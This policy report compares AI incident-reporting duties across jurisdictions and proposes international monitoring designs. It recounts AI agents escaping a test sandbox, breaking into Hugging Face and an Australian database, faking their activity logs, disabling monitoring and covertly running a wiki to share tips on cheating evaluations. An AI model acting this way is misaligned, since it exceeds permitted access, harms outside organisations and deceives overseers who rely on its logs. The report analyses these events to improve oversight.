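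These are general cybersecurity rules, however. The duty to report falls on whoever runs the affected network, so a developer whose AI agent damages another company's computers may not have to report it. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring of AI risks but does not create a separate reporting requirement for AI incidents.

Chinese officials must keep the state and commercial secrets they learn confidential. The Data Security Law of 2021 also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. A Chinese developer would be unwise to send anything to an international data centre without asking officials first, even though the centre is neither a court nor a law-enforcement agency.

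### The duties compared

| | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | US federal framework | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 2027 | Voluntary, completed August 2026 | In force; incident rules since November 2025 |
| Trigger | Model above 10^25 FLOP; serious incident | Critical safety incident with a model above 10^26 FLOP | Same as California | Model's cyber capabilities; threshold classified | Public service that could influence opinion; serious network incident |
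| Content | Evidence that the model meets the threshold; events, harm, cause and response for incidents | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, link to internal use | Same as California | Early access to the model; other details unpublished | Algorithm and security assessment; effects, cause and response for incidents |
| Deadline | Two weeks for models; 2 to 15 days for incidents under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Up to 30 days before release | Before launch in practice; 1 to 4 hours for incidents |
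| Recipient | Commission's AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Federal agencies | CAC and its provincial offices; also police and sector regulators for critical infrastructure |
| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Framework itself is secret | Officials must protect state and commercial secrets |
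| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | None published | Suspension of service; fines of up to 10 million yuan in the worst network cases |
| May another government receive it? | Yes, foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement | Federal government; no mention of foreign ones | "Other governmental entities", not defined | Not known | No provision for foreign governments |

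### How many reports have there been?

Almost no figures are public. California's Office of Emergency Services will begin publishing an annual report on 1 January 2027, with anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first report is due a year later. Neither report will include details that could reveal trade secrets or endanger security.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. If California's first report contains no incidents, that will be weak evidence that the models are safe, because few events qualify as incidents.

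The European Commission must publish a list of the models it considers a systemic risk, but the AI Act does not require it to publish the number of incident reports. China is more open about filings. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes the names of generative AI services that have completed the filing process, of which there were 346 by the end of March 2025, but the names do not help a foreign government estimate how much computing went into the services.

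### One break-in under each law

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with their usual safety filters switched off, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models were not supposed to have access to the open internet, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected them to outside software libraries. They then moved through OpenAI's research network to a computer with internet access and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems.

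Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it without knowing where it came from. It announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test days after Hugging Face had shut it down, and made this public the following week.

California received no mandatory report. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had been killed or injured, and nobody had shown more than $1 billion in damage. KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

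That last point is debatable. The law excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas this test was designed to make models hack. Mission Local reports that investigators later found the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could argue that this was deception that the test was not designed to produce, but the state would still have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

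New York's law would probably have led to the same result if it had been in force, because it uses the same definition. Its 72-hour deadline applies only to incidents that a company has to report.

The EU's rules fit the event better. The Code of Practice commits its signatories, including OpenAI, to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. However, the AI Act does not apply to testing before a model goes on the market, and the agents ran on both GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun to release to selected partners, and a more capable unreleased model. The Commission also could not yet have fined OpenAI in July for failing to report.

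An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED. No published federal rule required it to. China's regulator was not entitled to a report either, because the affected networks belonged to American companies.

The results would have been different if the agents had shut down a hospital's computers and a patient had died. The table compares the two cases as if New York's law were already in force.

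| Authority | The Hugging Face break-in | A similar attack that kills a hospital patient |
|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | No report required | Within 15 days |
| New York Department of Financial Services | Probably no report required | Within 72 hours |
| EU AI Office | Within 5 days, if the rules apply to the model | Within 10 days, or 2 if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure |
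| US federal government | No published duty | No published duty specific to AI |
| China's CAC | No report required | Within 1 to 4 hours, from the hospital, if it is in China and the incident is serious enough |
| Governments with no reporting law of their own | Nothing | Nothing |

Under these laws, governments in most of Africa, Asia and Latin America would receive no report in either case, unless the attack broke some local law. They could read the companies' blog posts, as everyone else did in July, but Hugging Face and OpenAI published those voluntarily.

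Other incidents took longer to become public. Mission Local reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May and that the public learned of it months later from Reuters. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. SB 53 covered none of these incidents either.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of the law led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, also concludes that California needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. According to the study, many governments are likely to want reports when AI models cause serious harm within their borders. A government with such a rule would hear about an attack on a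 local hospital but would still depend on others for early warning of the same model's attacks elsewhere.

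## Can a shared system rest on what companies say about themselves?

In an AI monitoring system, most data on training runs and incidents would come from the developers being monitored. Their reports would still be useful, but other countries could rely on them only if somebody could check them or if companies had little to gain by hiding the truth.

A company's report can mislead for four reasons, which call for different remedies:

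- Honest error: the company counts some chips twice, or the people who write the report never hear what another team saw. Better records and outside audits help more than threats of punishment.
- Unclear categories: two companies experience the same kind of event, and only one of them calls it an incident. They need a common definition with worked examples.
- Selective reporting: everything in the report is true, but the company leaves out other events. Readers need a second source to find the gaps.
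- Deceit: the company knowingly files false information. To prevent this, somebody has to be able to detect the lie and punish it.

### When does the truth pay?

A company that cared only about money would report truthfully if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from hiding

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a frontier developer $100 million in legal bills and delayed sales. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent, the penalty for hiding the incident has to exceed $500 million to make reporting the cheaper choice. At a 5 per cent chance, it has to exceed $2 billion.

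California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would not deter this company even if it were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover would be $1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of $40 billion. That would deter it if the chance of being caught were above about 8 per cent. These figures leave out the customers and staff a company might lose after a scandal. They also leave out the legal bills that a company caught hiding an incident usually has to pay anyway, which make hiding a little less attractive than the formula suggests.

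A body that only passed on data could not fine anyone. Its members would have to punish false reports under their own laws, and in countries without such laws the only penalty would be bad publicity. The body could still make detection more likely, because many governments could compare the same report with their own information.

Deterrence does not help with incidents the company has not noticed. Heavy penalties for known incidents could discourage a company from looking for them, unless the law also punished it for failing to look.

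### A fortnightly account of compute

The Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures that Dean and Larsen proposed in November 2026 are a detailed attempt to make companies' own figures checkable. Dean and Larsen want developers to slow down by moving compute away from research that makes AI more capable. Competitors and the public would need some way to confirm that a company had really done so. The process has four steps:

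1. Logging. The company records every job on its chips, with the number of chip-hours, the user, the type of chip and the time. An entry for a research job also identifies the code, the datasets and any AI agent that started it. An entry for a customer's request identifies the model and the amount of text, and includes the conversation unless the company has promised not to keep it.
2. Classification. The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours. AI software and human staff then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Work that makes models both safer and more capable counts as capabilities work. The company estimates separately how much of its compute is idle.
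3. Disclosure. The company publishes the results, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, its estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities work. Projects that use more compute are more likely to be in the sample.
4. Audit. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the disclosure with sample figures for a company before and after it slows down.

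| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company in the example has a strong motive to cheat. Dean and Larsen also consider a cap of 15 per cent on capabilities work, which would make the company give up more than three-quarters of the compute it now uses for it. They call the basic method "not sufficiently robust" under this kind of pressure. A company might use computing that the log does not cover, or label capabilities research as something else. Mislabelling can happen without an outright lie, because staff who have to meet a target will tend to choose the convenient label. Executives might also lie, or employees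 might hide work from them.

Dean and Larsen think additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. They published the proposal quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail, so the figure is better read as a design goal than a measured error rate.

A six per cent error is small for judging how a company divides its compute, but large for ruling out a particular training run. If the error is a share of total compute and the developer has the equivalent of a million H100s, the unexplained part would be equivalent to 60,000 H100s. At the speed in the earlier examples, that could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 48 days.

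An earlier plan from the same group avoids some of the arguments over labels. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a company spend a minimum share of its compute, for example 25 per cent, on safety work and publish nearly all the code and results. Auditors would only have to confirm that the company had published the work. Anyone could then check the published work for capabilities research, and the company would have little reason to include valuable research because its competitors could copy it.

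An important advantage of the compute disclosures for a shared system is that they would be public, so every government could read them at the same time without a treaty. The detailed logs would stay with the company and its auditor. Dean and Larsen want companies to first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks they publish under California's SB 53, and later move them to financial reports or another channel with real liability for false statements. They expect that liability to make chief executives check the figures more carefully, which would also reduce honest errors.

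Governments could compare companies' disclosures with outside estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of how much compute five large developers use for research and for inference. But outsiders recently overestimated how much compute Anthropic used for training, so the comparison would probably reveal only large discrepancies.

### What OpenAI reported about the Hugging Face break-in

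The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of self-reporting because OpenAI, other companies, outside investigators and journalists have all published information about it.

At first OpenAI could not have reported the break-in because it did not know its own agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May one of the company's teams had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal software server. The leaders who handled the problem did not know about the message board. They fixed the security flaws they had found and let the evaluations resume, and by 8 July the agents had built a new board.

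On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. A security alert on 19 July prompted the investigation that connected OpenAI's agents to the attack a day later. According to a talk by OpenAI staff, reported by Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them.

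A duty to report serious harm would have made little difference before 20 July. A duty to report near misses might have helped in late May, but only if the team that saw the warning signs had passed them on.

OpenAI went public quickly once it knew about the attack. OpenAI (2026) published a first statement on 21 July and added to it a week later. Hugging Face published its own 23-page report at about the same time as OpenAI's seven-point update, according to Fortune (2026). A victim such as Hugging Face has its own logs and may notice an attack first, so a shared system should accept reports from victims as well as developers.

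On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. The same day, two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research published a separate investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It changed the public account considerably.

| Question | OpenAI's statement of 21 July | What came out by 26 August |
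|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model" | About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model never intended for release |
| How many agents took part? | No figure | About 700 in the attack and 1,200 on the message board |
| What did they want? | Answers to the hacking test | Mainly to learn how the test was scored, since they could already produce the answers |
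| When did the trouble begin? | No date | Agents were leaving each other messages during training in May |

The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and took no payment for the assessment. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and supplied the data. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not include whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts of agents' work, chosen because they showed signs of the intrusion. It later added a broader set, and the investigators revised their report substantially.

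To see whether the transcripts were complete, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 random messages from the message board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. An auditor of compute logs could use the same technique by checking whether the company's log contains entries that match a separate record.

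The investigation also showed that a company may unknowingly pass on false information from AI systems that write or analyse its logs. At least 96 of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had faked, apparently as small experiments. There was too much material for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They did not notice it lying but could not rule out that it had.

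### What came out later

The hijacked German website, which Reuters revealed in early September, was a wiki. According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's agents used it as a message board for about two months to trade tips on cheating in evaluations. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff.

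Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that OpenAI knew about the wiki before the attack on Hugging Face. Part of his evidence is that the site received visits from OpenAI's internet addresses just before the agents' activity stopped. If he is right, it matters that the wiki fell outside the investigation OpenAI had agreed with METR and Redwood. In its 28 July update, OpenAI said it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. That could be true despite the wiki episode, but nobody reading the update would have guessed that the episode had happened.

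Different authorities also received different information. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki but would not say when. Two members of the US Congress had asked OpenAI after the July attack whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them says the company refused to answer. A shared system that passed OpenAI's report to all its members would have given the US government the same information as the Commission.

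Part of the problem was that nobody had agreed what to call these events. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first treated the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security breach and later as misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The EU's code of practice has no deadline for an event like the wiki takeover, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

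OpenAI has since begun to report such cases more systematically. In September it published a voluntary framework and six incidents, and admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October the list had 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. OpenAI did not discover three of the latest four until August or September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*), so some of the delay came from poor monitoring rather than a decision to stay silent.

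### Outsiders and employees

OpenAI and Anthropic now let outside assessors work inside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station in banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

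These arrangements should make selective reporting harder, because an assessor working inside the company can learn of an incident without waiting for the company to announce it. Their value depends on what the assessors are allowed to examine. Anthropic seems to give METR broader access than OpenAI's agreed scopes allow, but neither company has to give a foreign government anything beyond the published reports.

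Redactions are less damaging if readers know about them. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the July investigation, but the published report begins with a statement on whether the redactions affected its conclusions, and it marks where OpenAI removed details of how the main model was trained and used. A shared system could require a similar statement with every report, so that members would at least know whether anything had been removed.

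Employees are another check. California's SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the state's attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The EU's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025.

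The California protection might not have helped the employees who knew about the German wiki. The law did not require OpenAI to report the episode, and nobody has shown that the episode posed a catastrophic danger. The employees went to journalists, whom the law does not list as recipients of protected disclosures. If a shared system widened the definition of an incident, governments would need to widen the protection for employees to match.

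### Reporting without punishment

OpenAI's disclosures have brought it legal trouble. Fifteen states demanded answers about the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California then sued, asking a court to make the company change its practices and give up the profits from them. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general also cited OpenAI's later report that its agents had disabled monitoring. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Another developer with similar incidents could reasonably conclude that it was safer not to disclose them.

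Aviation regulators have dealt with this problem by making it less risky to report. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

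The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and has had a clean record for five years. Crimes and accidents are excluded. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

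An AI version could cover near misses such as the message board that OpenAI's team saw in May. The international body would collect the reports, and governments would promise not to fine a company for anything it reported promptly. In the earlier example, this might cut the cost of reporting from $100 million to $10 million. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, the penalty for hiding the incident would then need to be just over $50 million, instead of more than $500 million. The scheme would not cover incidents that caused serious harm.

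Anonymity would be much harder to provide than in aviation. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so an expert could often guess which company had sent a report. A pilot has a personal interest in preventing the next crash, whereas a developer may profit from continuing a risky project. Radar and flight recorders also provide evidence independent of pilots' reports, so a pilot who hides a serious error may well be found out.

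Voluntary reports are good for learning about new dangers but, as NASA itself warns, they cannot show how common a problem is.

### Iraq's incomplete declarations

Reports on compute are more like the declarations states make to the IAEA. During the 1980s Iraq declared its nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors regularly checked that the material was where Iraq said it was. Meanwhile Iraq was secretly developing ways to enrich uranium for a weapon. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, the same site the inspectors were visiting.

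The inspectors concentrated on declared material and seldom looked for anything else. Iraq's secret programme was discovered only after the Gulf War of 1991, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. Even then, Iraq denied having a secret enrichment programme. It admitted to one in July, after inspectors photographed trucks carrying away the equipment.

An audit of a developer's compute log could fail in the same way, confirming that every entry was correct without revealing a cluster the company had left out. The IAEA responded to Iraq with the Additional Protocol of 1997, under which states declare more of their activities and inspectors can visit more places and take environmental samples. For AI, chip registries and power meters could provide some of the independent evidence.

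Even a false declaration can be useful. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. The agency's samples indicated that it had done so several times, and the discrepancy led inspectors to ask for access to two more sites. Without the declaration, the inspectors would have had no official figure to contradict. A developer that published its compute use every two weeks would likewise give other governments a specific claim to test against chip sales, electricity use and their own intelligence.

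## What do governments already tell one another about AI?

Governments have few arrangements for sharing what they know about AI, so a report that a company files in Brussels or Sacramento usually stays there. The newest arrangement is a channel for warnings about serious incidents, which the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026. The OECD, the G7 and a network of government testing institutes run older exchanges with more participants, but these mostly carry information that is already public or soon will be.

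### A channel between Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. They did not discuss export controls on chips. China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during that month's trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi approved the channel a few days later, when Xi visited Washington.

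The United States and China each published a very short text on AI cooperation, and the two are almost identical. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text has "AI incidents". Both texts also set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

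The two names seem to mean the same thing for now. But if American officials came to use "super intelligence" only for the most advanced systems, an accident with an ordinary model would fall under the Chinese text but not the American one.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel for the United States and China to alert each other to serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in command of the technology. China's public summary did not list those topics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

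According to EconoTimes, the public statements do not cover who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, or what either side should do after an alert. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test and enters the computers of a Chinese electricity company. Officials in Washington might see a minor breach that the company can sort out alone. Officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from American internet addresses, and without a warning they could not easily tell it from espionage or preparation for an attack. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries about this kind of misreading.

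It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. On 8 October, when asked for the date of the first meeting, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson referred the reporter to the department in charge, according to Beijing Daily. Neither government had announced a date by 17 November. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen two days later. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

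The following day Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These accounts do not mention a separate session between officials or any progress on the incident channel.

Even if the channel worked as Bessent describes, it would be very different from the test-ban system. It would have only two members, and each would send a message only after deciding that something serious had happened. Other countries would hear about an incident only if the United States or China chose to tell them.

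Copying the channel for everyone else would be clumsy. If all 188 states that have signed the test-ban treaty wanted a direct channel to each of the others, they would need:

188 × 187 ÷ 2 = 17,578 channels

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the other 186 states might settle for one channel to each of those two countries. That still makes 373 channels, including the one between Washington and Beijing. A common data centre would need 188, and every member would get the same message at the same time.

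### Designs for a better hotline

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, had been working on such a channel before the governments agreed to one. After the May summit, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh published provisional recommendations in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They explain that the two countries' existing hotlines would not be enough, because one of the military lines requires 48 hours' notice for a call, the staff on these lines lack the expertise to judge an AI incident, and the two governments have no shared definitions or procedures for such incidents.

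The lines have also failed in political crises. Calls on the hotline between Beijing and Washington went unanswered after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Elmgren and Koh would therefore put the new channel in civilian agencies. The State Department could run the American end, with technical help from the federal centre that tests AI models. China's foreign ministry could work with the internet regulator, the CAC.

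They define an incident narrowly, as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This would include an AI system attacking power grids in several countries. It would probably exclude most of the incidents OpenAI disclosed in 2026, which were serious as warnings but did not require an emergency response.

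Like the Vienna data centre, the hotline would carry technical facts and leave governments to discuss blame elsewhere. But Vienna's facts come from the treaty's own stations, while a government using the hotline would be reporting an accident involving its own country's technology and could leave out anything embarrassing.

Elmgren and Koh want participation to be voluntary, but a Chinese commentary takes a firmer line. 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people involved on the Chinese side and previewed the November talks in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It expected the talks to cover which incidents a country must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it does not comply. It argued that without notifications there would be no collection of cases to show how the risks are changing.

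If reporting were a binding duty, a government's silence would be better evidence that no serious incident had occurred, because hiding one would mean breaking its word. But neither country could easily prove that the other had known about an incident, and negotiators might spend years on penalties that nobody could enforce. A voluntary channel could start much sooner. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests beginning with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

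Regular use would also help keep the channel working in an emergency. Elmgren and Koh recommend routine exchanges for this reason, and cite the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center as a model for organising the channel. That centre and its Russian counterpart exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under the New START arms treaty before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Nearly all were routine, such as notices that a missile had moved from one base to another.

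Governments could send a short message over an AI channel every week, even when they had nothing to report. A missed message would then be noticeable, as it is when a seismic station stops transmitting. Each message would still contain only what the sender chose to include, so the channel would provide regular contact more than continuous measurement.

Hotlines also do little to help governments learn from incidents. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren therefore propose a standing body through which the two governments would agree on definitions, routinely share information, set notification procedures and review incidents. They base it on the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. Its subgroups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists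 and company representatives.

The review may be the most valuable of these jobs. OpenAI's first statement on the break-in at Hugging Face was wrong or incomplete on several points that an outside investigation cleared up a month later. A government that received only the first alert would have been misinformed.

### Four requests to the Security Council

Two days before the channel was announced, the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France called the meeting. Four of the speakers wanted better ways to share information about incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), but they differed on what information should be shared.

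Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Without a common definition, the total of different countries' reports would be meaningless.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a notification system for incidents significant to global security. This would spare governments many minor reports. However, the developer or its government would probably decide which incidents were significant, and other governments could not check the ones left out.

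Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for fast and accurate systems to report and classify incidents. He also wanted secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to share new vulnerabilities and threats. Speed and accuracy are hard to combine. OpenAI, for example, first treated the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security breach and only later as a case of misalignment.

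The test-ban system deals with this by sending out a rough automatic analysis first and a reviewed bulletin later. A monitoring system for AI could do the same, with a first notice that gives only the time, the systems affected and whether the incident is still going on. The classification could follow once experts had studied the evidence.

Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, went furthest by suggesting that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. Of the four proposals, his would produce the data most like a seismic recording, because experts in any country could study the traces and reach their own conclusions. It would also be the hardest to put into practice, because traces can contain passwords and other people's data, and there can be too many to read easily. The outside investigators of the July attack had so many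 transcripts that they needed an AI model to help read them.

The proposals could work together. A short notice could go to every government at once, a standard report could follow in a few days, and the trace could go to experts who need to check the report. But participants at the meeting did not agree on who would run such a system, and the American representative warned against letting international dialogue drift towards "global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation notes.

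### A foreign agent in a government database

On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that in June an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said that one of its models had entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during internal training and evaluation. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

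About three months passed between the event and the prime minister's announcement. The harm seems to have been small, but the case raises a question for any monitoring system: how does a government find out that another country's AI has been inside its computers?

It could look at its own logs. A web server normally records each visitor's internet address, the time and the pages requested, so a log can show that somebody opened a restricted page, but it seldom shows that the visitor was an AI agent. The address might belong to a cloud company with thousands of customers, and an agent with a stolen password looks much like an employee. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the July attack, but still did not know where it had come from.

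The developer has the other half of the evidence, in records that show what the agent was trying to do and which outside computers it contacted. But someone at the company has to examine them, and OpenAI did not discover some of its May and June incidents until August or September. The company then has to decide whom to tell. No published US rule required it to tell the US government about an event like this, so the US government might have had nothing to pass on to the Australian government.

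Journalists or outside investigators may discover an incident first, as Reuters did with the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had hijacked. But a government can hardly plan its security around these discoveries, because they depend on luck, such as whether an employee decides to call a reporter.

A shared system could combine the two sets of logs in a fairly simple way:

1. After each large test, the developer lists every outside computer that its agents entered or tried to enter without permission, with the times and the internet addresses the agents used.
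2. The data centre that runs the system sends each entry to the country where the outside computer is located, and sends all members a version without the names of the victims.
3. That country's security staff search the affected computer's logs for the same addresses at the same times.
4. If they find a match, they report what the agent did there. The developer then compares this with its own record.

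A country would not have to accept the developer's opinion of how serious the event was. It would get the information in days rather than months, as long as the developer checked its own records promptly. Other members would learn that agents from a particular test had been breaking into government websites, and could look for the same addresses in their own logs.

The method has weak points. The agents in the July attack moved through several computers before they reached Hugging Face, so the victim's log may contain an address the developer does not recognise. Some of the agents also faked parts of their own activity records. A government with few security staff might not be able to search its logs, much as a country without a national data centre can make little use of seismic recordings.

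Under the test-ban system, Australia can analyse recordings of a distant explosion without asking the country responsible. The AI agent entered a computer in Australia, so Australia had some evidence of its own, but it needed an American company to explain it.

### Wider exchanges

Four wider schemes already collect information about AI from several countries, each for a different purpose.

| Scheme | Who takes part | What it carries | Amount |
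|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident monitor, since 2023 | OECD staff and software; anyone can read it | News reports of harm or danger from AI | Drawn at launch from about 150,000 English-language articles a day |
| OECD common reporting framework, 2025 | Any government or organisation that adopts it | A standard form for describing an incident | 29 fields, 7 of them mandatory |
| G7 Hiroshima reports, since 2025 | Companies and other organisations that volunteer | Answers about how they manage risks | 20 organisations in the first round |
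| Network of AI safety and security institutes, since 2024 | Institutes or government offices from nine countries and the EU at launch | Testing methods and results of joint tests | Three joint tests by July 2025 |

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, runs the first two. Its monitor uses software to pick out news articles about harm from AI, group those that describe the same event, and sort the events by type of harm, industry and who was affected. The monitor distinguishes incidents, which led to harm, from hazards, which plausibly could have.

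The monitor provides more equal access than the test-ban system, because the public can use it as well as governments. It also collects information every day without waiting for a complaint. However, it relies on journalists to report incidents. Software that reads the news could not have found the Australian case in June, because nobody had reported it, and the event would have appeared as new in September. The number of incidents in the monitor also depends on how interested the press is in AI. A ChatGPT failure in New York may produce hundreds of articles, while a similar failure of a local system in a small country may produce none in English.

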